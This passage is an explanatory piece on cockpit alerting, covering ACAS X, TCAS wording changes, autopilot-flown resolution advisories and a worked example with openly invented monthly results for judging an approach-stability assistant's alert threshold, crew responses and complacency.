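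ACAS X, the successor to the present TCAS logic, is meant to reduce needless alerts. It replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table computed in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. The table is calculated to balance the risk of collision against the drawbacks of alerting. Developers have tested ACAS X mostly on simulated encounters, so the predicted benefit depends on how they assume pilots will respond.

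Misunderstanding had a simpler remedy. The alert "Adjust vertical speed" was changed to "Level off", which states the result pilots have to achieve. Pilots flew 3% of RAs in the wrong direction in EUROCONTROL's 2011 data and 1% in the later radar study, by that study's more careful method. The two studies used different definitions, so the fall does not measure the effect of the new wording, but it is what one would expect if the wording had worked.

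### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* starts from EUROCONTROL's finding that more than 40% of RAs are not followed correctly, and describes AP/FD TCAS, a second function besides TCAP. If the autopilot is engaged, it flies the RA; otherwise, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it.

Having the autopilot fly RAs should help most with late, weak and excessive responses, which are most of the failures in the radar data. By the more lenient of the two methods used on that data, crews followed about 550 of every 1,000 RAs. Pilots' reports suggest that they deliberately decline, or cannot follow, about 110 of every 1,000. If pilots still did not follow those and the autopilot flew the rest correctly, the number followed would rise to about 890. This is a rough upper limit, because the two figures come from different studies and pilots do not always have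 the autopilot engaged. The function also would not help a crew that had selected the mode in which TCAS gives no RAs.

Automating the response changes what pilots have to trust. With a conventional TCAS, pilots must trust the instruction enough to disconnect the autopilot and follow it, as IATA and EUROCONTROL's guidance requires. AP/FD TCAS requires them to leave the autopilot engaged while it departs from the controller's clearance, sometimes close to other traffic they can see, and to notice if it does not respond. Pilots who move between aircraft with and without the function need two opposite habits, and they all need practice flying an RA by hand in case the autopilot is off. Fighter pilots at first resisted giving Auto-GCAS similar control.

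Automating the response to an approach assistant's alerts would be a poor remedy for disregarded warnings at the assistant's present accuracy. The SafeClouds model would give about 249 alerts in 10,000 approaches, 37 of them false. If each alert triggered a go-around, there would be roughly nine times as many go-arounds as the 27 that crews flew in the large study of recorded approaches. Automation would also turn a Level 1 system into a Level 2 system, and Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

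### A monthly review

Suppose a large airline flies 40,000 approaches a month and has switched on the display in a randomly chosen half of its aircraft. In the other half, the model runs but crews do not see its alerts. The airline can use these hidden alerts to measure how many would have been true and what crews do without them. Displayed alerts are harder to judge, because an alert looks false once the crew has heeded it and slowed down in time.

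The table gives three invented results for such a month. A response means the crew began to correct the approach or went around within 15 seconds, and a true alert means the approach was outside limits at the gate.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display off: alerts recorded | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Display off: true alerts | 450 (30%) | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Display off: crew acted anyway | 375 (25%) | 150 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
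| Display off: unstable, no alert | 330 | 380 | 380 |
| Display on: alerts shown | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Display on: crew responded | 450 (30%) | 190 (38%) | 275 (55%) |
| Display on: unstable despite alert | 420 | 385 | 330 |
| Display on: unstable, no alert | 330 | 380 | 530 |
| Crews who explained why they did not respond | 600 | 200 | 150 |
| Not noticed | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Misunderstood | 20 | 95 | 5 |
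| Not believed | 210 | 20 | 15 |
| Thought needless | 310 | 55 | 105 |
| Overridden | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The alert threshold in result A needs to change. Results A and B come from the same model, but A uses a lower threshold and so gives 1,000 more alerts. Raising the threshold to the level in B would remove 950 false alerts, but also 50 true ones. The extra alerts are worth giving only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alert. Crews have noticed the false alerts, and 520 of the 600 who gave a reason for disregarding an alert did not believe it or thought it needless.

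In result B the alerts are right four times in five, but nearly half of the crews who gave a reason had misunderstood the message. The display raised the response rate by only 8 points. The airline should first consider training, and can check whether that is the right remedy by comparing crews who have had the simulator session with those who have not. If both groups misunderstand the message equally often, the wording is at fault. Fifteen fewer unstable approaches in a single month could easily be due to chance. If the gap is no wider after six months of better training and wording, the assistant is taking up crews' attention for very little benefit, and the airline should consider withdrawing it.

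In result C, the aircraft with the display had 860 unstable approaches that month and the others had 780. The result looks like the best of the three if only flagged approaches are counted, because crews responded to 55% of alerts and 70 fewer of those approaches ended unstable. But unstable approaches *without* an alert rose from 380 to 530, far more than chance would explain. The most likely explanation is that pilots had begun to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the approach was stable. The airline should switch off the display while it checks for other differences between the two groups of aircraft, and withdraw the assistant if it finds none.

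An airline with 4,000 approaches a month would need ten months to collect as much data, so smaller operators should pool their results. Once the display is on throughout the fleet, the airline has no comparison unless it keeps the display off in a few aircraft, perhaps one in ten, with the pilots' agreement. If the share of true alerts in those aircraft fell from 80% to 65%, the airline would know the model needed attention before pilots learned to ignore it. Each update can also change the model's error rate, so pilots need to know the new figures before they fly with the updated version.
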